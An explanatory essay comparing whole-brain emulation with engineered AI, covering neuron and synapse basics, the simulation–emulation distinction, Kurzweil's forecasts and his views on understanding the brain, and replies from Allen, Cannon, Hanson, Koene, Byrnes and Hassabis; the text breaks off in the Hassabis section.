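# Whole-brain emulation or engineered AI: Kurzweil's copying thesis, understanding function first, and learning from little data

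## What brain emulation and engineered AI are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, though writers differ on how capable it must be. The human brain already does all of that work, so one possible way to build AGI is to copy the brain. Whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal workings at a chosen level of detail. Engineered AI is designed and trained by people without copying any particular brain, and includes all the chatbots and coding agents of 2026. The two approaches need different data, different amounts of computing and different kinds of knowledge, and people who expect AGI disagree about which will produce it.

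### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and sends out signals of its own. Incoming signals push the voltage across its membrane up or down, and between signals the voltage leaks back towards its resting value. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its output fibre, and the voltage resets. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models in large-scale work, consists of a single equation for the voltage and a rule for the threshold and reset. Spikes are fairly rare. The survey *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second for neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus, with some cortical neurons reaching 10 to 20 or more during a task.

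A synapse is a junction where one neuron's spikes act on another neuron. Synapses differ in strength, and some make the receiving neuron more likely to fire while others make it less likely. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. It leaves out a good deal, because electron microscopes show a synapse's location and size but very little of its chemistry, which helps determine its strength.

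Synapses also change with use, a property called plasticity, and neuroscientists think that learning and memory depend on it. In one well-studied rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker when the order is reversed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, sorts synaptic changes by duration: short-term changes last from a fraction of a second to seconds, long-term changes in strength develop over minutes to hours, and the growth and loss of whole synapses changes the wiring over days to weeks. Slower changes involve more molecular machinery, and their rules are less well understood.

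The usual totals for a human brain are about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. Both are less certain than they look. The neuron count comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that the four counts varied so much that they can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five older women's brains and counted 61 to 73 billion. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defended the usual figure, although Lent's own group had produced the lower count.

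Synapses are harder to count. Zanichelli and colleagues cite 164 trillion, give or take 17%, for the neocortex alone, but give only a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives 180 to 320 trillion. The LessWrong memo's figure of 170 trillion is therefore probably low for a whole brain. It is still usable as a working number, because even if it is off by several times, that error is small compared with the uncertainty about how much detail a copy must include for each part.

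### Emulation and simulation

Neuroscientists often use "simulation" and "emulation" as synonyms. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish them, following Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier roadmap for the field, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation matches the original's outputs when given the same inputs, but does not necessarily reproduce the internal process that caused them. An emulation matches the outputs because it runs the same internal process, at a chosen level of detail.

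The survey's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but it would probably go wrong in situations unlike anything in the diary, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diarist never wrote down, the model would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

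Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a system have an internal state x, which a rule f updates at each step from the current state and the input I, and let a second rule g turn the state into visible output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This second condition rules out a model that gets the right outputs only through a clever choice of G. The diary model fails it because none of its internal steps correspond to steps in the diarist's brain.

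Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that two runs from almost identical starting points drift apart, and a brain very probably contains such dynamics. But people think coherently even though their brains are noisy, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A successful emulation would then do something the original person might well have done, though not necessarily what they would have done.

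Nobody knows what level of detail a brain emulation needs. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and ignores the electronics, because engineers know that only the bits matter. A brain emulation may also need to include more than neurons and synapses, such as hormones, non-neuronal cells, and the signalling molecules that adjust whole circuits at once. The web edition of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum: nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, and a model that runs on the timescale of spikes. That list omits plasticity, but Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay for lay readers, counts it among the things that any viable emulation must have.

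Usage is still inconsistent, even within this small group. In the essay, Schons argues that language models are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers or muscles. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), Schons calls them brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour. The second usage fits the survey's definition better, since a model whose architecture differs from the brain's can't be an emulation but can still be a simulation.

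### What an emulation requires

Building an emulation takes three capabilities: recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and modelling the two together on a computer.

Researchers record brain activity in a living animal by inserting electrodes or by genetically altering neurons so that active cells glow under a microscope. To map the brain, technicians preserve it chemically after the animal dies, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice. Software then traces each neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. Since mapping destroys the brain, any recording from that brain has to come first.

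The model represents each neuron as a formula with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the cell recovers after a spike or how strong a synapse is. According to Schons, a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers or more, and detailed versions often have millions. The connectome determines which formulas feed into which. Researchers use some of the recordings to set the remaining numbers and hold others back to test whether the finished model predicts anything. Observing a brain often isn't enough to determine the numbers, because quite different settings can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments in which researchers switch chosen neurons on or off and see how the others respond. An emulation also needs a body, real or virtual, to provide sensory input and carry out its movements.

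### Engineered AI, and the difference between training and running

Most engineered AI today is an artificial neural network, a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Its basic unit multiplies several incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The unit resembles a neuron in little else, and most such networks have no spikes. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, works on text cut into tokens, which average a little less than an English word each. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the actual next token more probable, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. This method is called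 gradient descent, and most of training consists of repeating it over an enormous body of text. Developers usually then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Running the finished network is separate from training it. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, so what a user types affects the answer only as part of the input. The computation for both training and running is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training requires a total number of FLOP once, while running a network or a model brain at a given speed requires a certain number of FLOP every second, written FLOP/s.

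A brain does not separate learning from acting in this way. The review article *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (2025) describes synapses as contact sites that both transmit signals and store them. The synapses that produce a person's behaviour are also changed by it. This is a problem for emulation because even a perfect connectome is a snapshot, and a model built from it with fixed synapses resembles a trained network whose weights no longer change. Such a model might respond to what is in front of it, but it could not form lasting memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that its behaviour would stay plausible for seconds or minutes. To keep it plausible for longer, the modeller needs the rules of plasticity as well as the wiring. These rules are hard to observe because learning them means following particular synapses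 for hours or days in an intact brain, and the microscopes that resolve synapses well enough to map them work only on dead tissue.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a full account of any information-processing system covers three levels: what the system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. A cash register, for example, computes a sum because the customer owes the total of the prices. Its procedure might be to add column by column and carry the tens, and its hardware might be cogwheels or a chip. Someone could copy every cogwheel without knowing what a sum is, and someone who knew only that the machine adds could build a different one that does the job equally well.

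Researchers who want to copy a brain start with the hardware, in the hope that the copy will also reproduce the procedure and the function. Those who take the function-first approach start by finding out what the brain, or some region of it, computes. They then look for a procedure that computes it, and treat the cells as one possible way of carrying that procedure out. Engineered AI fits this scheme less neatly. Engineers give a network a goal, such as predicting the next token, and use training to find the procedure, which they usually cannot work out from the finished weights. The goal is a score to improve rather than a theory of intelligence, and in recent years improving it has produced a surprising amount of ability.

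Marr's levels also help clarify the claim that a copy could work "without understanding", which Sandberg and Bostrom present as a hypothesis. They say an emulator needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which the brain changes from one moment to the next. It does not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, and they think researchers could learn everything about the parts "without gaining an insight" into how the parts produce intelligence. Copying a brain would therefore still require a theory of the synapse, including its plasticity, but not a theory of thought. They also grant that knowing what a circuit is for might help researchers choose which facts to collect. Someone who favours understanding function first will ask how anyone can tell which details are safe to leave out before knowing what the circuit does.

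### The three positions

The copying thesis is that general intelligence can come from duplicating a brain's parts and wiring in software, with no theory of how the brain thinks. People usually attribute it to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, but he rejected its strongest form in print in 2011. The function-first view is that researchers must work out what a brain computes before a copy of its parts can work, or at least that in practice they will work this out first. Those who favour engineered AI expect general intelligence to come from a system that people design and train, and some also think it will have to learn from far less data than today's models use.

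Brain emulation and engineered AI differ in the data and computing power they need. An emulation needs measurements of a brain, which come only from slow physical work on tissue. A language model needs text, which is easy to copy, but it uses more than anyone could read in a lifetime. This is why there is interest in data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given amount of data. An emulation also has to simulate every synapse it includes, whether or not that synapse contributes to intelligence, while an engineered system only has to run the procedure it uses. The copying thesis and the function-first view disagree about whether a copy can run before anyone understands it, but this matters much less to engineers who aren't trying to copy a brain.

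The last disagreement is over timing. Schons expects a human brain to be running on a computer within the next few decades, while *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If engineers build AGI first, emulation might still be useful for medicine or for studying the mind, and AI could do much of the work of building emulations.

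## Kurzweil's forecast and the case for copying the brain

Kurzweil had spent decades working on pattern-recognition software, including speech recognition, when he predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it could not tell it from a person. He treats passing the test as a sign of human-level intelligence, in which he includes creativity, musical ability, physical movement and emotional understanding as well as reasoning. He also predicted that 2045 would bring the Singularity, a period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Both forecasts depend on the price of computing, but the 2029 forecast also depends on how soon researchers can learn from the brain.

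### How Kurzweil arrived at 2029

Kurzweil's argument begins with the computing power a dollar buys, which he found had grown exponentially through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He estimated that by 2005 it was doubling about every year. A $1,000 computer that year did a little more than 10⁹ calculations a second. He projected that this would reach 10¹⁶, the rate he allowed for a human brain, by 2025, or by about 2020 with specialised chips and unused time on other computers.

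He then applied the same reasoning to brain scanning. By his count, the resolution per unit of volume of scanners that work from outside the skull was doubling every twelve months. Doubling the number of distinguishable points in a cube of tissue improves the detail along each side by only about 26%, so a tenfold gain in that detail takes ten years. The most common scanners of 2005 could at best separate points about a millimetre apart, while the thinnest nerve fibres, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, measure 50 nanometres or less. Closing that gap at Kurzweil's rate would take about 43 years. He was counting on nanobots to close it sooner. These robots, the size of blood cells, would travel through the brain's capillaries by the billion and record neurons from close by. He expected them in the 2020s, but as of 2026 nobody has built one that can do this.

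Better scans are useful only if researchers can turn them into working models. Kurzweil thought they could do so almost as fast as the data arrived, and in 2005 he counted models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. One of his main examples was software by the hearing researcher Lloyd Watts that locates and identifies sounds in real time, based on studies of particular neuron types and their connections. In another, researchers in San Diego wired electronic neurons into a network of living neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of firing pattern as an all-living one. Databases of scans and models were doubling in size about once a year, so he concluded that researchers would understand every region in detail within two decades.

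Based on these trends, Kurzweil expected supercomputers to have enough power by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. He expected software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade.

The computing part of the argument can absorb large errors. Kurzweil calculated that if a brain needed a thousand times more computing than he allowed, the Singularity would slip by only about eight years, and a billionfold error would delay it by about 21. The modelling part can't absorb errors this way. He calls computing power "necessary but not sufficient" and thinks that understanding how the brain organises it matters more, yet his evidence of growing understanding is mostly growth in scanner resolution and database size. Either could double every year without anyone learning what a brain region does. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil,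 The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument, also points out that he never measures progress in software in years or compares it with progress in hardware, so he hasn't shown that the software will be ready in time.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from hardware alone. He projected that by then, each year's new computers would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. But he expected a year's new computers to match humanity's combined capacity in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts found no clear reason why the singularity should come only at the much higher level.

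### Two levels of detail

Kurzweil separates reproducing what brains can do from reproducing a particular person. For the first he proposes functional simulation, meaning software that does what a brain region does without modelling every neuron in it. He estimated the cost by scaling up from three regions:

- The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that matching the retina's detection of edges and motion takes about 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the tissue that does this work, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.
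- Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ calculations a second. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
- A simulation of part of the cerebellum at the University of Texas used about 10⁴ calculations a second for each neuron. With 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ as a more cautious figure. For memory, he started from estimates that an expert masters about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, such as chess positions or meanings of words. He assumed that this is 1% of what a person knows and that each chunk takes a million bits, which gives a total of 10¹³ bits.

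Uploading a person means capturing that individual's memories, skills and personality, and here he counts neurons and connections directly:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 signals a second × 10³ calculations per signal ≈ 10¹⁹ calculations a second

The last factor covers the complicated behaviour of a neuron's branches. Storing 10⁴ bits for each of 10¹⁴ connections takes 10¹⁸ bits of memory.

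| | Functional simulation | Upload of a person |
|---|---|---|
| What the software reproduces | What each region does | The neurons and connections of one brain |
| Calculations per second | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| Memory | 10¹³ bits | 10¹⁸ bits |
| Hardware for $1,000 | About 2020 to 2025 | Early 2030s |
| Result | Turing test passed by 2029 | Uploading by the end of the 2030s |

The thousandfold difference is roughly how much computing is saved by understanding what a brain region does. All three of the lower estimates come from regions whose function researchers could already describe well enough to program. A modeller who didn't know what a region was for would have to reproduce its neurons in detail, which takes the larger amount of computing. Because the forecast for 2029 uses the lower figure, it assumes that people will understand the brain's regions before they build the machine.

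### What Kurzweil says about understanding

Some support for attributing the copying thesis to Kurzweil comes from a conversation recalled in 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory and risks of AI. Yudkowsky had asked Kurzweil why he kept talking about modelling the human brain, and Kurzweil answered, in Yudkowsky's paraphrase, "Because that way we don't have to understand intelligence." Yudkowsky objected that working without understanding would be the hardest approach. Kurzweil replied, again in paraphrase, that people won't believe anyone can understand intelligence, but brain modelling clearly shows that AI is possible, which is why he talks about it.

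The second reply changes the meaning of the first. Kurzweil was choosing an argument that sceptics would accept. Someone can argue that AI is possible because a brain could be copied completely, yet expect AI to arrive some other way. The account is one participant's memory of what the other said "in effect", so the published texts should count for more.

In the 2005 book's passage on uploading, Kurzweil grants that someone could in theory copy a brain by capturing all the necessary details without understanding its overall plan. He then writes, "In practice, however, this is unlikely to work." He argues that modellers have to know which details are essential. At a synapse, for example, they need to know which molecules matter, and whether their amount, position or shape is important. He thinks they can confirm such choices only by confirming a theory of how the brain operates, which he expects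 to happen when a functional simulation passes the Turing test. His timetable therefore puts uploading about a decade after human-level AI. So he had rejected the strongest form of the copying thesis six years before the 2011 exchange in which he is usually said to have done so.

The other reading is still understandable, because the book presents the brain as a blueprint engineers can use and devotes many pages to nanobots and uploading. Kurzweil also uses "emulation" loosely. He often uses "functional emulation" to mean software that matches what a brain region does, which Sandberg and Bostrom would call a simulation. In a talk published two years later, *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil (2007) used the phrase again but added that he didn't think simulating every neuron was necessary. He expected progress to come from combining general AI research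 with the study of the brain.

In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that the brain is too complex for anyone to understand on Kurzweil's schedule. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that they had cited only a 2001 essay of his and had not answered the arguments in his book. He also denied proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information.

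Kurzweil illustrated the alternative with the pancreas. A researcher studies how one islet cell, the kind that releases insulin, responds to blood sugar and reduces that behaviour to a simple rule. The same rule is then repeated for all the other islet cells, leaving out most of the chemistry that keeps each cell alive. Kurzweil had used the same organ in 2005, when he described experimental implants that measure glucose and release insulin without simulating any cells. In the 2007 talk, he acknowledged that a brain has far more intricate wiring than a pancreas, but he argued that the principle still holds because models of whole brain regions turn out to be simpler than models of single neurons.

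The pancreas example makes his position clear, but it is an easy case. Doctors knew that the pancreas regulates blood sugar before anyone designed an artificial one, and they can check the device by measuring glucose. Researchers have no equally simple measurement for checking a model of much of the brain, especially the parts involved in reasoning. The example shows how to simplify a region once its function is clear, but not how to discover that function.

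By 2013 Kurzweil believed that he had found much of it himself. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, he gave the same date as before, 2029. He also described a theory of the neocortex, the layered outer part that makes up about 80% of the human brain. In this theory, it consists of about 300 million copies of one module, each with roughly 100 neurons. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and together the modules form a hierarchy. He admitted that this contradicts much of neuroscience, which assumes that different regions use different algorithms. If the theory is right, the task is much smaller than the one he described in 2005, when he expected researchers to work through several hundred specialised regions.

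Language models were then developed without a detailed scan of anyone's brain. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both of his dates and cited the language models GPT-4 and Gemini as evidence that progress was on schedule. His introduction attributes AI's recent breakthroughs to better algorithms and large amounts of data, whereas his 2005 timetable had relied heavily on brain scans. The brain still has a place in his forecast, but as something people will extend by connecting it to layers of virtual neurons running on remote computers.

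The introduction also updates the computing trend. By Kurzweil's figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys, after inflation, grew about 11,200-fold in the 18 or so years after 2005. That is a doubling about every 16 months. Doubling every year would have produced a more than 200,000-fold increase.

Together, these texts support the function-first reading. Kurzweil thinks researchers will learn what the brain's parts do, largely by studying the brain, and then write software that does the same. He uses the idea of a complete copy to show sceptics that AI is possible and to set an upper limit on how much computing it could need. Other writers have argued that a copy could work without a theory.

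### The case that a copy needs no theory

The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon also replied to Allen's article, six days before Kurzweil did, and the two replies contradict each other. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) accepts that people may take a long time to understand the brain but argues that this doesn't matter, because scanners already let researchers model systems they don't understand. He says brain scanners are improving exponentially. If that continues, he expects working models of human brains this century, unless experts have underestimated the necessary detail by many orders of magnitude. He also argues that if thinking depends on the brain's pattern rather than its material, a detailed enough model will really think, whether or not anyone can explain how.

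Allen had objected that scans must capture how a brain works over time as well as how it looks at one moment. Cannon agrees, but sees no reason why scanners should improve only in spatial resolution, and cites functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) as an example of progress. fMRI is a poor example because it measures blood oxygen. The machines Kurzweil described in 2005 also could not resolve single neurons, and they took about a second or more to produce each image, while a neuron's spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. Cannon's general point could still be right, but progress would require a different kind of instrument.

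Robin Hanson, an economist who attended the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, gives a better reason to think that understanding is optional. He compares copying a brain to porting software, or moving a program to a type of computer it was not written for. A programmer can do this by studying the program and rewriting it. If the program is long and undocumented, it may be easier to write an emulator, software that makes the new computer carry out the old machine's instructions, and then run the program unchanged. The programmer then has to understand the old machine but not the program. In this comparison, the neurons and synapses are the old machine, and whatever makes a person intelligent is the program.

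This is a good answer to Allen, because the work of building an emulator doesn't depend on how complicated the program is. The comparison is weaker for the machine itself, because engineers designed old computers around a fixed list of instructions and usually wrote a manual, while scientists have to discover by experiment how neurons and synapses behave. A brain also changes its own wiring as it learns, so the program and the machine are harder to separate than in a computer.

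Sandberg and Bostrom say that porting requires scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect larger ones only in ways that a simpler description can summarise. In a laser, vast numbers of atoms interact with a field of light, but physicists can predict how the beam builds up and fades without following the atoms. In a turbulent fluid, they must simulate the small-scale motion to predict the large-scale motion. If the brain has scale separation at the level of synapses, for example, modellers can replace a synapse's chemistry with a formula for its effect on signals. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale separation at any level.

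Their roadmap also describes a trade-off between knowledge and computing power. They list eleven levels of detail, from models of whole mental functions down to quantum physics. Models near the top need little computing but much understanding, because someone has to write down what each brain area computes. Models lower down use simpler, better-known rules but need far more computing. A modeller who can't tell which details matter can therefore include more of them and buy a bigger computer. This makes Kurzweil's price trend more useful to the copying thesis than to his own position, since cheaper computing can partly make up for the lack of a brain theory but can't produce the theory. The trade-off has limits, because a more detailed model also has more unknown numbers, which only measurements can fill in.

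According to Sandberg and Bostrom, if a model has the right parts, the larger behaviour should appear by itself. Suppose that the brain uses rhythmic firing to bind separate features into one concept, and that the rhythm results from the properties of individual neurons and their connections. A correct model of these would produce the rhythm even if its builders did not know about it.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not go as far as Cannon. They write that "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Kurzweil makes nearly the same observation about knowing which details matter. He concludes that a theory of the whole must come first, while they expect partial knowledge, mostly of low-level processes, to be enough.

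### What the argument assumes

The first premise is that the brain proves that general intelligence is possible. Nobody disputes this, and it gives copying one advantage over any new design, because the original already works. The premise doesn't establish that a computer can run a copy, which would require the computer to calculate everything in the brain's activity that affects behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom list this as a separate assumption. That assumption is empirical, since a careful emulation that kept failing would count against it. Cannon's claim that the copy would really think is philosophical, and AGI doesn't depend on it.

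Copying a brain also depends on being able to measure how its components behave and model them accurately. Small-scale work gives this premise some support. Sandberg and Bostrom name two circuits for which models had, by 2008, come close to the complexity of the real circuits: the one that controls a lobster's stomach and the one that drives swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. For most other systems, the models were far simpler than the tissue. Emulating a human brain would require measuring and modeling many more types of cell, including the rules by which their synapses change.

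Whether scale separation holds in the brain is also an open empirical question. In experiments, stimulating a single neuron has influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed, which suggests that a model can't safely average neurons into groups. It might still be safe to simplify what happens inside each neuron. Most of the experts Sandberg and Bostrom polled at their workshop thought the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations within cells. The participants thought building such models would require scanners that could resolve blocks of tissue measuring 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, and two suspected that at least the first emulations would need the states of individual protein complexes. These were informed guesses, since nobody had an emulation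 to test them on.

Supporters also argue that researchers can track their progress towards a copy. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted emulation, which has a well-defined goal, with AI, where they saw no clear measure of the remaining distance. They proposed a series of milestones:

1. an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan
2. a database that combines the two
3. a model that shows basic brain activity, such as sleep rhythms
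4. a model with the full range of human behaviour and learning
5. a model with one person's memories and skills

AGI would require only the fourth. This premise is more about method than about the brain, and it holds better for the early milestones than for the later ones. Anyone can measure how much tissue a laboratory has scanned, but the scan brings AGI closer only if it contains the details that matter. Researchers won't know whether it does until a model built from it behaves like a brain.

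The last premise is the copying thesis itself, which Sandberg and Bostrom include among their assumptions as "non-organicism". It is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it would have to be a copy that works before its builders can explain why. Faster scanners and cheaper computers make building such a copy more affordable, but they are not evidence that the thesis is true.

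## The case for understanding function first, and the muscle analogy

People who want to understand the brain before building AGI make three different claims. The first is that nobody can get a copy of a brain to work without understanding how the brain thinks. The second is that a copy might work, but researchers will learn enough to build something better before they finish it. The third is that AGI needs only the brain's algorithms, meaning the procedures it uses to solve problems, and engineers can ignore the cells that carry them out. A working copy that nobody could explain would refute the first two claims. Even then, the brain's algorithms might be cheaper to build than a copy.

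### Allen and Greaves on copying

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Allen and Greaves accept that the Singularity may happen one day, but not as soon as Kurzweil predicts. Their main reason is what they call the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it, so progress slows. Brain science also depends on new ideas, which don't come at a predictable rate.

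AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen and Greaves's argument into steps. Software for human-level AI could come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think all three are unlikely by 2045. Against duplication, they argue that even a good scan leaves out how the brain's parts behave, and that we know little about this and our knowledge isn't growing exponentially. AI Impacts found too little support in their article to judge its dates, because Allen and Greaves don't measure how fast brain science is progressing or how far it has to go.

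They illustrate the point about scans with a bird. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the modeller must also know "how everything functions together".

That phrase could mean knowing how each part behaves and affects its neighbours: how hard a muscle pulls, how far a feather bends, how air moves around a surface. A diagram contains none of this, so the objection is correct, but defenders of copying such as Cannon, Sandberg and Bostrom already accept it. The phrase could also mean having a theory of flight, but the example doesn't support Allen and Greaves on that reading. A modeller with correct rules for muscle, feather and air could combine them and see the simulated wing produce lift without knowing why it does. So the bird example shows only that copying needs a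 theory of the parts.

### Koene on how much a copier must understand

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, once thought that copying a brain needed rather little understanding of it. In Muehlhauser's interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), Koene described his method, which engineers call system identification. The modeller draws a boundary around a piece of brain and treats it as a black box, decides which incoming and outgoing signals matter, records them, and fits a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Koene's example was the neuroengineer Ted Berger's work on an artificial version of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Berger fitted functions that predict the spikes leaving a piece of tissue from the spikes entering it.

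The method requires knowing which signals matter, but not what the box is for. On an unfamiliar computer chip, for instance, an investigator should record whether each voltage is above or below a threshold and ignore the heat. Koene also asked whether a good model of something isn't already an understanding of it, since biologists increasingly treat it that way. If so, the copying thesis and the function-first view differ mainly in the size of the box. Modeling each synapse as a box copies the brain, while modeling a whole region as one box produces what Kurzweil calls a functional simulation.

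By 2021 Koene was calling his earlier view "a bit naïve", because it assumed that researchers would collect the right data, choose the right model and convert one into the other correctly. Each of these steps needs testing. To test a model hippocampus, researchers first need a fairly good idea of how a human hippocampus works, before they can check whether the model matches one person's. He still thinks they can emulate someone without understanding everything about that individual.

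This is a significant concession from a leading advocate of emulation, and the reason is practical. Researchers could test a finished copy of a whole brain without any theory, by talking to it. But if it produced only noise, they wouldn't know which of its billions of parts was wrong. If they knew what each region should do, they could find errors one region at a time.

### How complicated the parts are

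Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and studies how the brain's algorithms might work, is more pessimistic about copying. Byrnes (2023), in *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading*, describes cases in which the low-level parts turned out to be much stranger than the simple picture of a neuron suggests:

- When a mother nurses, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes milk flow. Researchers needed decades to build a model, published in 2008, that produces these pulses from the properties of single cells. It includes chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The researchers knew what they were trying to reproduce, and these neurons are unusually easy to reach.
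- An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food learns to avoid it, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. A new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons, which last about three and eight hours. Someone who recorded these neurons for a few seconds at a time would find their behaviour inexplicable.
- Many receptors don't open a channel straight away but start a chain of reactions inside the cell. The chain can alter the cell's plasticity rules or switch genes on and off, over almost any length of time.

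Byrnes then compares the number of kinds of low-level part, which researchers must describe to copy a brain, with the number of functional circuits, which they must describe to reverse engineer it. Copying looks attractive if the brain builds a great many circuits from only a few kinds of part, but Byrnes suspects the two numbers are similar. He estimates that there are at most hundreds or low thousands of circuits, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes specify the brain and the rest of the body. The same limit applies to the kinds of part, though, and nobody has counted them or the circuits.

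The oxytocin case is good evidence that building up from cells is slow even when the goal is clear, but weaker evidence that understanding has to come first. The researchers knew from the beginning what the neurons did, and it still took them decades to get a model to do it. Because they knew the function, they could tell when they had succeeded. Without that knowledge, they might not have noticed that anything was missing.

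### Whether understanding arrives first

In the 2007 discussion where he recalled his conversation with Kurzweil, Yudkowsky argued that copying the brain, even if possible, is a poor forecast of how AI will be built. Nobody builds walking robots by duplicating human nerves, muscles and bones. In his view, people who make real progress on walking begin to understand it, and then have no reason to do it exactly the human way. He expects the same with intelligence, because building more detailed models also teaches people about the higher levels. He suggests that copying seems plausible to people only because they can't imagine having solved the mystery.

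His other example was flight. Many early flying machines had feathers and a beak, and they didn't fly. Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017) reports a similar comparison by the physicist Max Tegmark. The French engineer Clément Ader modelled his steam-powered aircraft on bats and could hardly control them. The Wright brothers tested designs in a wind tunnel to find the best flying machine instead of trying to imitate an animal.

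These examples count against copying an animal's appearance, which is much less than the copying thesis proposes. Ader reproduced the shape of a bat's wings but not the muscles and reflexes it steers with. If he had reproduced the whole bat, it would have flown. His failure shows the danger of copying a few features without knowing which ones matter, and Kurzweil and Koene have the same concern about copying brains.

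A better reason to expect understanding to come first is that partial knowledge of a brain is useful, while a partial copy usually isn't. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes emulation research because a project that had solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems would have no working emulation, but its results could help other people build more capable AI. Schons regards the same effect as a benefit, and describes emulations as instruments for studying the computational solutions that evolution found, so that engineers can use them elsewhere. How much the research would help AI depends on what researchers learn. A rule that the neocortex uses to learn from experience might be very useful, but the chemistry of one receptor probably wouldn't be.

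### The brain's algorithms as the target

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer who co-founded the AI company DeepMind that year, described a plan to use the brain as a guide but not copy it. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) reports that he wanted to know which algorithms the brain uses, not how neurons and synapses carry them out. He wanted to work out, for instance, how people get from perception to abstract knowledge, such as from seeing buildings to knowing what a city is. He said machine learning had no good method for this at the time. His group would look for the brain's method using brain imaging and single-cell recordings, then write software that did the same job, perhaps quite differently, since silicon doesn't have the brain's constraints. He thought AGI by brain emulation was at least 50 years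 away.

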